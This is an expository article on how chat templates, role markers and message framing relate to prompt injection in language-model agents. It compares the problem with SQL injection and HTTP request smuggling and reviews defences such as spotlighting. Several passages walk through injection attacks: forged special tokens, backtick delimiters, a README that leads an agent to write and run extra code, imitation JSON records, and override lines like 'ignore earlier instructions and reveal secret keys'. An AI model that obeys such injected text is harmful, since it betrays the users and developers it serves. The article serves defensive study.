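# Message boundaries and prompt injection in systems built from language models and tools

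## How separate messages become one sequence of tokens

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. An outsider puts instructions into text that the software will later pass to the model, such as a web page, an email or a CV, and the model follows them as though they came from the person it works for. The attack exploits how the software combines text. A language model takes in one sequence of text and computes a likely continuation piece by piece. The application therefore has to put many separate texts into that one sequence, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's earlier replies and documents from elsewhere.

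Each of these texts is a message, a unit of content that one component sends to another. The receiver needs a rule, called the framing, for finding where each message begins and ends. Programs have exchanged framed messages for decades, and they can apply such a rule exactly. A language model has no such rule in its code, so it infers the boundaries, usually well, using what it learned from the many examples of framed text in its training data.

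### One request through an agent

An agent is an application in which the model can also call tools, which are ordinary programs that search the web, read files or send mail. For example, a user might ask an agent with a browser tool when a museum opens on Sundays.

The application begins with a list of messages. Each message has content and a role, which is a label for the kind of source the text came from. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public description of how OpenAI's models should behave, lists five roles: system for messages from OpenAI, developer for the company that built the application, user for the end user, assistant for the model's output, and tool for the output of a program. The museum list has a developer message, which describes the browser tool, and a user message with the question. At this stage the boundaries are exact, because the two messages are separate objects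 in a program's memory and text typed into one cannot end up in the other.

The model cannot take a list of messages, so a chat template, a rule that ships with the model, turns the list into one string. It copies the contents in order and adds role markers, the strings that open or close a labelled message. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used library of models, explains that a chat model still only continues a sequence, and that the markers are a convention each model has to learn. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were trained from the same base model, but Mistral's template puts a pair of bracketed markers around each user message, while Zephyr's puts a marker with the speaker's role before every message. Either model would perform far worse with the wrong markers. Many templates also end the string by opening an assistant message for the model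 to write. If the application leaves that out, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

Next the tokenizer, a separate program, cuts the string into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number. The model receives only these numbers.

The model then generates tokens. It needs the museum's website to find the opening hours, so it writes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and some arguments, usually in JSON, a plain-text notation for named fields. According to OpenAI's guide to the harmony response format, which its gpt-oss models use, the call's header names a recipient, such as the browser's "open" function, and the call ends with a marker that signals the surrounding program to stop generating. The call is only a request. The program parses it, fetches the page, puts the page's text into a new message under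 the tool's name, and adds that message to the list.

The template then renders the longer list of messages, the tokenizer converts it to tokens, and the model again works from the complete sequence. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injection, describes the model's input before each turn as a rendering of everything so far: the system prompt, the list of available tools, the request, and every action with its result. In the gpt-oss format, the input even includes the reasoning that the model wrote before its tool call.

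After one pass through this loop, the sequence contains both the developer's instructions and a page written by someone neither the developer nor the user knows. The page is an untrusted span, a part of the model's input that an outsider may have written. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts this with conventional programs, which can give each kind of input its own interface. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that in an agent, only the markers distinguish a system instruction from a tool's output, and that the model processes both through the same attention mechanism, the operation by which each position in the sequence draws on the others.

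### The same conversation in three forms

Suppose a user asks "What is 2 + 2?" and the model answers "2 + 2 = 4." The message list has two entries, one with the role user and one with the role assistant. The harmony format renders the question as a string containing a start marker, the word "user", a marker that opens the content, the question itself, and an end marker. The answer follows in the same string, after a short reasoning message left out here.

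OpenAI's guide also prints the token numbers for the model's side of this exchange. Set against the guide's list of markers, the last fourteen numbers line up with the answer like this:

| Message list | Rendered string | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| a new entry | start marker | 200006 |
| role: assistant | assistant | 173781 |
| a further field | channel marker | 200005 |
| channel: final | final | 17196 |
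| the content field | content marker | 200008 |
| content: 2 + 2 = 4. | 2 + 2 = 4. | 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19, 13 |
| end of the entry | return marker | 200002 |

The channel, a field particular to this format, separates text for the user from the model's reasoning. The digit 2 has the token number 17 both times, and the plus sign shares a token with the space before it. The return marker appears only while the model is generating, so the application must replace it with the ordinary end marker when storing the answer for the next turn.

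The numbers from 200002 upwards are reserved tokens, single vocabulary entries that the designers set aside for structure. Everything else in the table, including the word "assistant", is an ordinary subword, an entry for normal text. *Inside the Prompt* (Yeung, 2026) shows the same for GPT-4o, where "system" has the number 17360 whether the markers around it are real or merely typed. The reserved tokens are what signal to the model that a role name is coming.

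The characters that spell out a marker can also become ordinary subwords. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, ran the assistant marker of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini through its tokenizer twice. He got one reserved token, number 32001, with the default setting, and six ordinary subwords with a setting that splits such strings. The model therefore receives different inputs from a string that looks the same to a person. In the procedure that Yeung describes, the software tokenizes the content of each message before adding the reserved tokens, so a forged marker that an outsider has typed into a web page comes out as ordinary text.

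### How typed labels became role markers

Users originally typed role labels themselves. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) recall in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that in 2020, GPT-3 might respond to "What is 1+1?" with "What is 2+2?", because the model continued the text. People learned to write "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it. The model's training data contained plenty of dialogue in that layout, so the likely continuation after "Assistant:" was an answer. With ChatGPT in 2022, software began adding the labels, and users could no longer change them. The tool role was added later for the results of simple function calls, and then became the channel through which agents receive everything from outside.

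According to Ye and colleagues, nobody planned role markers as a security mechanism, and their history helps explain why they make an odd one. Typed labels worked by making some continuations more likely than others. The reserved tokens that replaced them work the same way, with much more training behind them. Models also still respond to the old cues. Ye and colleagues found that a model can internally treat text as a user's merely because it sounds like a user, whatever markers surround it.

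### Prompt injection and the comparison with SQL

Prompt injection is text in an untrusted span that a model follows as an instruction. Many writers also use the term for attempts that fail. *The Claws in Plain Sight*, a 2026 study of data leaks through tool calls, calls an injection direct when the attacker personally supplies the text to the model, typically as a user message, and indirect when the attacker plants the text in outside content that the application later adds to the model's input. The Model Spec gives a mild example of direct injection, in which a customer tells a car dealer's sales assistant to ignore its instructions and sell him a car for one dollar. In an agent, an injected instruction can affect actions as well as the reply, because it can influence which tool the model picks, what arguments it supplies, and how it interprets the results of earlier calls.

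Indirect prompt injection threatens any system that reads the open web on someone's behalf. The examples in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) include browser agents, chatbots with search, and small custom programs that extract product data from shop listings.

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is a language for querying databases. If a program builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into the middle of a command, a visitor who types the character that closes a quotation can get the database to run the rest of the input as part of the command. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the input and sends the input separately, so the database's parser, which interprets commands, treats the input as data whatever characters it contains.

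In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, accepts that the two attacks are similar. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV that contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate, and the model treats that data as an instruction. But he thinks the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix is coming. A database engine handles commands and values differently, so its designers could enforce the separation. A model only computes the next token from the tokens so far. Training can help by making the model more likely to treat a marked passage as data, but no component inside the model checks that it does. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, and he recommends limiting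 what a model can do when an injection succeeds.

The comparison does hold one step earlier, in the tokenizer. Willison's post quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who likens tokenizers that turn typed markers into reserved tokens to SQL injection. That seems right, since a tokenizer follows a fixed rule, and a developer can fix the problem exactly by encoding outside text only as ordinary subwords. Outside text then can't produce reserved tokens. But the words of the CV still reach the model, which may follow instructions in them because it has only learned a boundary and has no parser to enforce it, as a database does.

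### Where it ends, who sent it, what it may command

Where a message ends, who sent it, and which of its instructions the assistant should follow are separate questions. Answering one doesn't settle the others, though people often discuss prompt injection as if it did. For example, suppose a user pastes in an article and asks for a summary, and the assistant follows an instruction in the article's postscript to forward private emails. This can happen even when the markers correctly show where the user's message ends.

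That case comes from the Model Spec, which says the assistant should write the summary and ask whether the user meant to include the postscript. The user role is also correct in a sense, since the user sent the whole message, but it doesn't show who wrote the article pasted inside. *RAISED* assumes that tool results are the only part of an agent's input that comes from untrusted sources. This assumption is convenient for an experiment, but the pasted article violates it. Roles are coarse in other ways too. The tool role covers both a calculator's output and a stranger's web page, and the Model Spec allows developers to use the user role as a catch-all for data they want to give the model. Recording provenance, meaning which component or person each piece of text came from, requires finer labels than roles.

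Policy determines which instructions a message has the authority to give. *GreyZone* (2026), a paper on threats to agent applications, defines prompt injection as injected content that lacks the authority to issue the instructions it carries. Two OpenAI documents set slightly different policies for tool messages. The harmony guide ranks the roles for cases of conflict and puts tool last. The Model Spec gives tool messages, and quoted text in any message, no authority unless a higher instruction delegates some. The difference matters when a web page contains an instruction that conflicts with nothing. The ranking alone gives no ground for rejecting that instruction, whereas under the Model Spec it has no force. Both documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that the company's production models do not yet fully behave as the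 Model Spec describes. It also explains that the Model Spec avoids details such as token formats because they may change while the intended behaviour stays the same.

A developer also cannot solve the problem by having the model ignore every instruction in a tool's output. In an example from *RAISED*, a site asks for a confirmation code from the user's inbox, and the agent cannot finish the job without providing it. *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a benchmark of injections that stay close to the user's task, proposes a more workable rule, which is that outside content may guide the task but cannot by itself authorise a departure from it. A request for one confirmation code and a request for everything in the inbox can arrive in the same tool message, between the same two markers, so the model can apply this rule only by checking each request against the user's original question.

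## What makes a message boundary unambiguous to a program

A program doesn't have to judge where each message ends if the sender's framing allows only one reading. Framing is unambiguous when no two different lists of messages produce the same bytes. In mathematical terms, the function E that encodes a list as bytes is injective, meaning that E(L) = E(M) only if L and M are the same list. A decoder can then recover the original list from any bytes the sender produces. If two different lists produce the same bytes, no decoder can tell which one the sender had, because the bytes don't contain the difference.

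The simplest framing, which puts a separator character between messages, fails this test. If a sender joins its messages with a vertical bar, the lists `["a|b", "c"]`, `["a", "b|c"]`, `["a", "b", "c"]` and `["a|b|c"]` all become `a|b|c`, because each bar may be either a separator or data. A string with k bars has 2^k readings. This becomes a security problem when an outsider writes one of the messages. Suppose the first message is a customer's comment and the second is a shop's instruction to its warehouse. A customer who types a bar can then write text that the warehouse program takes for the shop's instruction.

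### Escaping and declared lengths

One repair is escaping, which means rewriting the data so that a delimiter inside it doesn't look like a boundary. The sender puts a backslash before every bar that belongs to a message, so the first list becomes `a\|b|c` and the second becomes `a|b\|c`. The receiver reads from left to right. When it reaches a backslash, it drops the backslash and takes the next character as data. An unescaped bar ends the message.

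The sender also has to escape backslashes in the data by doubling them, which is easy to forget. Otherwise, the list `["a\", "b"]` and the one-message list `["a|b"]` both become `a\|b`. Doubling the backslash turns the first list into `a\\|b`, which the receiver reads as the message `a\` followed by a boundary. An empty list and a list holding one empty message still both become zero bytes. The sender can avoid this collision by writing a bar after every message instead of between messages.

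The other repair is to declare the length of each message before sending it. *Netstrings* (Bernstein, 1997) defines a small format for this. A netstring consists of the length in decimal digits, a colon, the bytes and a comma, so "hello world!" becomes `12:hello world!,`. The two lists from before become `3:a|b,1:c,` and `1:a,3:b|c,`. The receiver reads digits up to the first colon, then takes exactly that many bytes without examining them, so bars, commas and colons in the data have no effect. The next netstring starts right after the comma and is read the same way, so the whole string has only one reading. The format also prohibits extra zeros at the front of the length, so each message has only one encoding, which helps when programs compare or sign the encoded bytes.

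Bernstein's argument for netstrings was mostly about memory. Many older internet protocols end each string with a carriage return and a line feed, the two characters that end a line. The receiver doesn't get the string's length in advance, so it has to keep allocating memory as it reads. Bernstein blames this convention for a famous security hole in Finger, an early service for looking up users. To avoid the extra work, a programmer set aside a fixed amount of memory and read the input with a function that didn't check whether it fitted. A netstring gives its length first, so the receiver can refuse a message that is too long.

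### Impossible symbols and random boundaries

Two other methods are also common. All four depend on a condition that some program has to enforce, and each has its own costs.

| Method | Condition | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Escaped delimiter | The sender escapes every delimiter and every escape character, exactly once | Both sides examine every byte, and the data may double in size |
| Declared length | Both sides count in the same unit | The sender must know the size before it starts, and one wrong count can displace everything after it |
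| Symbol that data cannot contain | A program checks or re-encodes the data so that the symbol never occurs in it | The format restricts the data or makes it longer |
| Random boundary | Nobody who writes the data can predict the boundary | The receiver has to search for the boundary, and a tiny chance of collision remains |

An encoding can make it impossible for a symbol to appear in the data. In UTF-8, the usual encoding for text on the internet, no character uses the byte value 255, so that byte could separate any two UTF-8 messages. But this works only if a program has checked that the messages are valid UTF-8. For arbitrary data, a sender can write each byte as two hexadecimal digits, which doubles the size, and use any other character as the separator.

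HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use to communicate, ends each header line with a line break, so header values must not contain line breaks. *RFC 9112*, the current standard for HTTP/1.1, describes an attack called response splitting that is possible when nothing enforces this condition. A server decodes part of a visitor's request and copies it into a header of its response, perhaps as the address for a redirect. If the decoded text includes a line break, the attacker can make one response look like two and write the second one. Developers often filter requests for encoded line breaks, but the standard treats this as a weak defense because the application may later decode the text in a way the filter doesn't cover. It recommends allowing only the core protocol library to write line breaks into the header section, which enforces the condition just before the server sends the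 bytes.

MIME, the format that lets an email carry attachments, separates the parts of an email with a boundary string. The email's header specifies the string, which then appears on its own line between the parts. A sender can choose the string at random so that the attachments are very unlikely to contain it.

Suppose the sender draws the boundary B from 2^128 equally likely values, and an attacker who can't see B writes q guesses into an attachment. Each guess equals B with probability 1/2^128. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

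P(some guess is right) ≤ 1/2^128 + … + 1/2^128 = q/2^128.

The bound holds even if the guesses depend on one another. It also holds if the attacker tries them one at a time against the same boundary and learns after each that it failed, because each failure rules out only one of 2^128 values. For a trillion guesses, the bound is about 3 in 10^27.

The bound assumes that B comes from a good random generator and that the attacker learns nothing else about it before writing the data. A sender that uses the same boundary for many emails breaks the second assumption, because anyone who receives one of them can read the boundary. The receiver must also compare the whole string exactly, because checking only the first half raises the bound to q/2^64. If the sender has the whole email, it can search the parts for B and draw again if it finds a match, which removes the remaining chance of a collision.

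### Where declared lengths go wrong

A declared length looks like the safest of these methods, since the receiver ignores the content altogether, but it moves all the risk into one number. (A length field inside a prompt is another matter, because a language model has no routine that counts bytes.)

The sender and receiver may count length in different units. The word "café" has 4 characters but 5 bytes in UTF-8, because é takes two bytes, so the correct netstring is `5:café,`. If the sender counts characters and writes `4:café,`, the receiver reads "caf" and the first byte of é, then finds the second byte where the comma should be. Bernstein's sample decoder stops with an error at that point. A format without a closing comma has no such check, and a receiver could take the leftover byte for the start of the next message. Programmers make this mistake easily because the standard length function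 in many languages doesn't count bytes, and tests in plain English won't reveal it.

An untrusted party may also write the number. A huge length can make the receiver set aside too much memory, or exceed the largest integer it can store. Bernstein's decoder reads at most nine digits for this reason, and RFC 9112 requires recipients to guard against integer overflow when they read sizes. A length that is too small is dangerous when a trusted program forwards an outsider's data, along with the outsider's own figure for its length, over a connection that also carries the program's messages. The receiver then reads the surplus as the trusted program's next message. An attacker who has their own connection gains little by lying this way, since they could send a second message openly. A program that forwards outsiders' data should therefore count the bytes itself.

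The HTTP standard requires a server that doesn't read the whole body of a request to close the connection, since it would otherwise mistake the remaining bytes for the next request. The standard also allows a client to discard extra data after a final response but forbids treating that data as a separate response.

A connection can also break off partway through a message. If the message declares its length, the receiver can detect that part of it is missing. Under the HTTP standard, a body with fewer bytes than its header declares is incomplete. Some HTTP responses declare no length and end when the server closes the connection, so the client cannot tell a finished response from one cut short by a network failure.

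Unambiguous framing doesn't by itself let a receiver detect truncation. If `3:a|b,1:c,` breaks off after six bytes, the receiver has `3:a|b,`, which is a valid encoding of a shorter list. The sender can prevent this confusion by wrapping the whole list in another netstring, `10:3:a|b,1:c,,`. The outer length is ten bytes, so the receiver can detect that the list is incomplete if fewer arrive.

Bernstein intended netstrings to nest like this, and each layer adds only a few bytes. Escaping nests badly by comparison, because each layer also escapes the backslashes from the layer before. A bar in the data needs one backslash after the first layer, three after the second and seven after the third.

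Sitaker (2021) points out in *Diskstrings* that a program needs outside information to tell whether a netstring contains more netstrings or plain data. For example, `12:3:foo,3:bar,,` could hold two short words or a single text of twelve bytes, and the length is the same either way. Sitaker suggests putting a letter in front of each netstring to mark its type. If a program instead guessed the type from the content, an outsider could create structure by typing text that looks like netstrings.

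### Two lengths in one HTTP message

HTTP/1.1 has two ways to mark the end of a message body. The Content-Length header gives the number of bytes. The Transfer-Encoding header can specify that the body comes in chunks, which suits a server that starts sending a page before it knows the final size. Each chunk begins with its own size in hexadecimal, and a chunk of size zero ends the series. Either method works alone, but if a message has both headers, they may indicate different ends.

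According to RFC 9112, some early programs sent a chunked body together with an estimated Content-Length so that the recipient could show a progress bar. That is why HTTP gives Transfer-Encoding priority over Content-Length instead of making the two incompatible.

When a message passes through several programs, they may place its end at different points. A website often has a proxy that inspects incoming requests and passes many people's requests to the main server over one connection. If the proxy uses Content-Length to find the end of a request and the server uses the chunks, an attacker can write a request that ends earlier for the server than for the proxy. The proxy treats the last part as body text, but the server reads it as the start of another request, which the proxy never inspected. This attack, called request smuggling, can carry a request past a proxy that would have blocked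 it.

Request smuggling is a case of parser disagreement, in which two programs read the same bytes as different messages. The proxy and server in this example each follow a consistent decoding rule, but their rules differ. The definition at the start of this section can't rule this out because it covers only what the sender produces. Every receiver along the way must also apply the same decoding rule.

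RFC 9112 forbids a sender to include Content-Length in a message that has Transfer-Encoding. If both arrive anyway, Transfer-Encoding overrides Content-Length, and the recipient "ought" to handle the message as an error. A proxy that forwards the message must first remove the Content-Length header. A server may reject the request or process it by Transfer-Encoding alone, but either way it must close the connection after responding, so that surplus bytes cannot be read as a new request.

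These rules work only if every program in the chain follows them, and they may fail even then. Nottingham (2021) told the HTTP working group that security researchers had found what looked like a smuggling vulnerability in a deployment even when the programs followed the specification's requirements closely. He asked whether the group could turn the "ought" into a firmer requirement, but the published standard still uses "ought". Programs can also apply the rules incompletely. According to an advisory that Mondoo lists, Netty, a Java networking library, removed the conflicting Content-Length header from HTTP/1.1 messages but left it in HTTP/1.0 messages, where a program further along might trust it.

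HTTP/2 builds the length into its own framing, which should have ended the problem, but many servers accept HTTP/2 from the visitor and then translate each request into HTTP/1.1 for the system behind them. *HTTP/1.1 must die* (2025), from the web security company PortSwigger, argues that this translation is more dangerous than using HTTP/1.1 throughout. The translation brings the number of major ways to interpret a message's length to four: Content-Length, Transfer-Encoding, HTTP/2's built-in length and an implied length of zero. The paper also argues that recent defences have mostly made the problem look solved, and the history supports this view. A format with a single length needs no priority rule, which every program would have to implement correctly.

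### Newlines in one protocol, lengths in another

Newer protocols between programs still use one framing rule per connection, though not all use the same one. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. An application can start a tool on the user's own machine as a separate process and exchange messages with it over standard input and output, the basic channels an operating system gives every program. The messages use JSON-RPC, a convention for calling a function by sending its name and arguments in a JSON object. The current rule, in the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), puts one message on each line and forbids newlines inside a message.

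This is the bare separator again, with a newline in place of the bar. It is safe here because JSON can be written without raw newlines. JSON doesn't allow them inside a quoted string, so a program that writes JSON replaces each one with two characters, a backslash and the letter n. A web page of forty lines fits into a JSON string on a single line. JSON does allow newlines between fields, where they only affect the layout, so the sender has to leave those out for every newline to be a boundary. MCP also requires UTF-8, in which the byte for a newline never forms part of another character, so a receiver can find the boundaries before decoding any text.

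Because JSON escapes newlines in the data, a real newline can mark the end of a message. This depends on the sender using a proper JSON library. If a programmer instead pastes outside text between quotation marks, that text can include a real newline followed by a complete message of its own. A more ordinary hazard is a forgotten debugging statement in the tool, which would print text between messages. MCP therefore forbids tools to write anything except valid messages to standard output and gives them a separate channel for logs.

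The Language Server Protocol (LSP), which connects code editors to programs that check and complete code, declares lengths instead. In Microsoft's *Language Server Protocol Specification*, each message starts with a Content-Length header, followed by a blank line and the JSON. Microsoft's *Base Protocol Specification*, an experimental document that separates the general parts of LSP from those about code, has the same rule and specifies that the length counts bytes and the content must be in UTF-8. The content `{"text":"café"}` has 15 characters, but its header must declare 16 because "é" takes two bytes. MCP also uses JSON-RPC but frames messages differently, although the November 2025 version of its specification credits LSP as an inspiration, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

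In LSP, the receiver gets the size of each message in advance, and the sender can spread the JSON over as many lines as it likes. But if the sender miscounts, the receiver can't tell where the next message starts. MCP doesn't require the sender to count, and a receiver that meets a damaged line can start again after the next newline. But the receiver has to read each line without having its length in advance, which was Bernstein's complaint about line endings. The two protocols seem about equally secure, as long as libraries do the escaping and the counting. In both, the framing determines only where a message ends, and two parsers may still interpret the JSON inside it differently.

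When MCP runs over HTTP instead, the sender copies some fields of the message into HTTP headers so that programs along the route can direct a request without parsing its body. This brings MCP closer to HTTP's old problem, because the same information is now in two places, and a header might name one method while the body names another. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) makes the body authoritative, and any version of the protocol that copies fields this way must define how receivers reject a mismatch.

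### Language-theoretic security

Language-theoretic security (LangSec), a school of security research, treats most of the failures in this section as one problem of format design. In *The Science of Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2011) argue that a huge share of insecurity comes from formats that nobody could process securely without solving provably unsolvable problems. Their approach treats the valid inputs to a program as a formal language, meaning a set of strings with exact rules for membership. The code that reads the input must decide whether a string belongs to the set.

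How hard that job is depends on the rules. A program can recognise the simplest languages, called regular, with a fixed amount of memory. The escaped format from earlier is regular, since its reader only has to store whether the last character was an active backslash. Context-free languages add nesting to any depth, like the brackets in JSON. The hardest formats can carry whole programs. To decide what such an input will do, the receiver would have to predict the behaviour of an arbitrary program. Computer scientists have proved that no general method can do this, even just to tell whether the program ever stops.

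The school therefore advises designers to keep formats context-free or simpler, and programmers to check an entire input against its grammar before acting on any of it. Simplicity also helps with parser disagreement. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) formalises the parse tree differential attack, which exploits differences in the structure that two programs find in the same input. Request smuggling fits this description. An algorithm can check whether two recognisers for regular formats accept exactly the same strings, but no algorithm can do this for context-free grammars in general. Developers of complicated formats can therefore only test for differences, and may miss some.

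Netstrings don't fit this advice well. No context-free grammar can express "a decimal number n, then exactly n bytes" for numbers of any size, so in theory netstrings are more complex than JSON's nested brackets. Yet Bernstein's decoder takes only a few lines of C. Classifying formats by grammar is a useful warning about those that gain features over time, but it's a poor guide to which of two small formats a programmer will implement correctly.

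The school also criticized Postel's robustness principle, which tells programmers to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012), in *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, credit it with a fundamental role in the design of the internet's protocols. It causes trouble for framing because two programs that accept malformed messages may repair the same message in different ways. For example, HTTP programs used to differ in how they handled a space between a header's name and its colon, which led to security vulnerabilities. RFC 9112 now requires a server to reject any request with such a space.

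## Delimiters and declared lengths written into the prompt

A prompt is only text, so a developer can write any of these framing devices into it. But a device that a parser follows exactly may be no more than a hint to a model. A proposal from March 2026 is a good test case because it uses one of these devices, the declared length.

The proposal, based on the comparison with SQL injection, is to create a standard way to escape user data in prompts. The application would wrap the data in brackets, together with a fixed label, the data's length in bytes and perhaps a hash. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from some bytes, and it almost certainly changes if any of them change.

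The example is a form with a field for the user's name. Someone enters "Bob", followed by a request to ignore earlier instructions and reveal secret keys, a blank line, the word "Continue." and another blank line. If the application pastes this straight into a greeting, it looks like part of the developer's prompt. In the proposed format, the entry begins `《userdata:73:7d1d…9a28:Bob.` and ends with a closing bracket. The count is correct. The first line has 60 bytes, "Continue." has 9, and the four line breaks add 4. (On a system that writes each line break as two bytes, the number would have to be 77.)

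The argument for the format has three steps:

1. Injection succeeds because the boundary between instructions and data is ambiguous.
2. A length and a hash remove the ambiguity.
3. So the model will treat the text inside the frame as data.

The claim about length is true for a program, because the format is a netstring with a label and a fingerprint added. But no published experiment seems to have measured whether declaring a length in the prompt reduces injection for a model, so the case for the format rests on the argument itself and on tests of related techniques.

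### What a model can do with the number 73

A program that reads a netstring counts off 73 bytes and copies them without examining them. A language model receives tokens, which don't correspond one-to-one with bytes. The answer "2 + 2 = 4." has ten bytes but reached the model in the earlier example as eight tokens. To find the end of the frame from the declared length, a model would need to have learned how many bytes each token stands for and keep a running total. A capable model might manage this for a short passage, but the software doesn't make it count or do anything when the total reaches 73.

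The hash is even harder to check. Its 64 hexadecimal digits suggest SHA-256, a common hash function that would process these 73 bytes in 128 rounds of arithmetic. A model can't plausibly do that while reading. It could call a tool that runs code, but then a program performs the check, and the model still has to decide to call the tool and copy the text into it exactly. A plain hash can reveal accidental damage, but it can't show who wrote the text, even to a reader that checks it perfectly. Computing it requires no secret, so an attacker can calculate a correct hash for any text and write a complete frame of their own.

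Even a correct count would protect a model less than it would a program, because the model has to read the contents to greet Bob or summarise his article, and those tokens can influence what it writes next.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence about escaping, the other exact method. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, received tool results in JSON and answered simple questions about them, such as who wrote the first comment. The attacker controlled one text field and filled it with an imitation of another record. The quotation marks inside the field were escaped, so a JSON parser would have found a single record with odd text in it. The models gave the attacker's answer in 31% to 43% of cases.

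The imitation didn't have to be exact. With GPT-5.2, curly quotation marks worked about as well as escaped ones, and attacks that used dollar signs instead still succeeded 39% of the time. These attacks pass data off as more trustworthy data rather than getting the model to follow an instruction, but they show that framing can be ambiguous to a model even when a parser can read it only one way.

Developers could instead delete every character that might pass for a delimiter. When Choi and colleagues tried this, the success rate of attacks on the JSON data fell to 3% or less. But accuracy on ordinary questions also fell, from 81–85% to 68–72%, because web addresses, file paths and other legitimate text contain the same characters.

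### Injections that leave the boundary alone

The argument also assumes that injection works because of ambiguity. An early demonstration, *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection* (Willison, 2023), shows that this is only partly right. A course for developers, produced in partnership with OpenAI, had recommended putting a user's text between rows of backticks and asking the model to summarise it. Willison typed the same backticks into his text, followed by a request for a poem about a panda, and ChatGPT wrote the poem. That attack does exploit an ambiguous boundary, and Willison noted that an application could prevent it by stripping the delimiters from the input or generating random ones.

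His next input contained no delimiters. It had a sentence about owls, what looked like a finished summary of that sentence, and then the request for a poem. The model again wrote the poem. Because the summary looked finished, a new task seemed the natural continuation, even though nothing in the input suggested that the backticks had closed.

This was one model in 2023, and two successes don't establish a rate, but a more recent failure is similar. *SecPO* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3.6-27B that its developers had trained to resist injection. In one test, a user asked it to repair a software environment, and a README file in the project claimed that the tests would pass only after further steps, including writing and running a helper program that used a weak hash function. The model repaired the environment and also wrote and ran the helper. The README didn't pretend to end early or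 to come from the user, so declaring its length in bytes would only have confirmed a boundary that the attack had left intact.

In the benchmark that included this case, the model still completed the user's own task in 75 of the 140 successful attacks. An injection like this adds to the task instead of replacing it, and the addition looks like part of the work. Ambiguous boundaries are therefore only one cause of injection. Even if the boundaries were clear, a model would still follow some injected text because the claims in it seem relevant to the task.

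### Spotlighting

A mark in the prompt that isn't exact could still be useful if it made a model less likely to follow instructions in the text it surrounds. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, a 2024 paper by Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft, introduced a method based on this idea. Spotlighting changes the untrusted text to give the model a clearer signal of where it came from. The developer's instructions explain the change and tell the model not to obey anything in the text.

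Spotlighting has three forms. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text. Datamarking replaces every space with a special character, so the whole text is marked and not only its edges. Encoding rewrites the text in a scheme such as base64, which a capable model can decode as it reads.

The researchers wrote 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to forget the task and output a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if the keyword replaced the whole reply. The table gives their figures for GPT-3.5-Turbo when asked to summarise the documents.

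| Form | How "Open on Sunday" reaches the model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | Open on Sunday | 50–60% |
| Delimiting | «Open on Sunday» | about half the undefended rate |
| Marking | Open^on^Sunday | 3.1% |
| Encoding | T3BlbiBvbiBTdW5kYXk= | 0.0% |

A warning without any marks made almost no difference to GPT-3.5-Turbo. When the models answered questions about marked documents, attacks still succeeded 8.0% of the time against GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1.0% of the time against GPT-4 (both June 2023 versions). Marking did not reduce GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores on four ordinary language benchmarks, but encoding did because the model often decoded the text incorrectly. The researchers therefore recommended encoding only for the strongest models of the time.

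They also looked for ways that an attacker who has read the developer's instructions could get around their methods. They advised against delimiting, since such an attacker can type the delimiter. Replacing spaces with a mark fails if the attack text has no spaces, so they suggested inserting marks at random places between tokens and choosing a new mark for each request. An attacker has one chance in N^k of guessing a mark made of k characters drawn from a set of N. If the encoding is a simple letter substitution, an attacker can write text that becomes a readable instruction once the application encodes it.

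Hines and colleagues say they don't clearly understand why spotlighting helps. They compare it to a stage in telephone history when networks sent dialling signals down the same wire as the conversation. Engineers moved the signals to frequencies outside those of speech, which prevented accidental interference, but people could still imitate the tones and make free calls. Telephone companies solved this by sending the signals through a separate channel. Spotlighting seems similar to using separate frequencies. It makes untrusted text look different, but the model still receives that text in the same sequence as its instructions.

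### Retests with attackers who adapt

The 2024 figures come from variations on one fixed attack. *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used test environment for agents, warns that it is extremely easy to build a weak defence that stops one particular attack, and that a fair test needs attacks designed against the defence being tested.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used AgentDojo to test spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's stock attacks had success rates as low as 1%. A search that kept revising its attacks in response to the defence raised the rate above 95% for both defences. People who attacked the same defences by hand found 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching.

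This result counts against delimiters more than against marking or encoding. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes spotlighting as using special delimiters, so it seems to have tested the form that Hines and colleagues had already advised against. Marking and encoding might resist attacks better, but their low attack success rates come from tests with attacks that didn't adapt, so a developer shouldn't expect the same rates against a determined attacker.

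More attempts also help attackers against the newest models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) compared models rather than delimiter schemes and found none fully robust. The best, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries and 66% when the attacker had the full budget.

### Delimiters that nobody can guess

Random boundaries work for programs because an attacker has almost no chance of guessing them. In a prompt, an attack can succeed even if the attacker guesses the boundary wrong or doesn't try to guess it.

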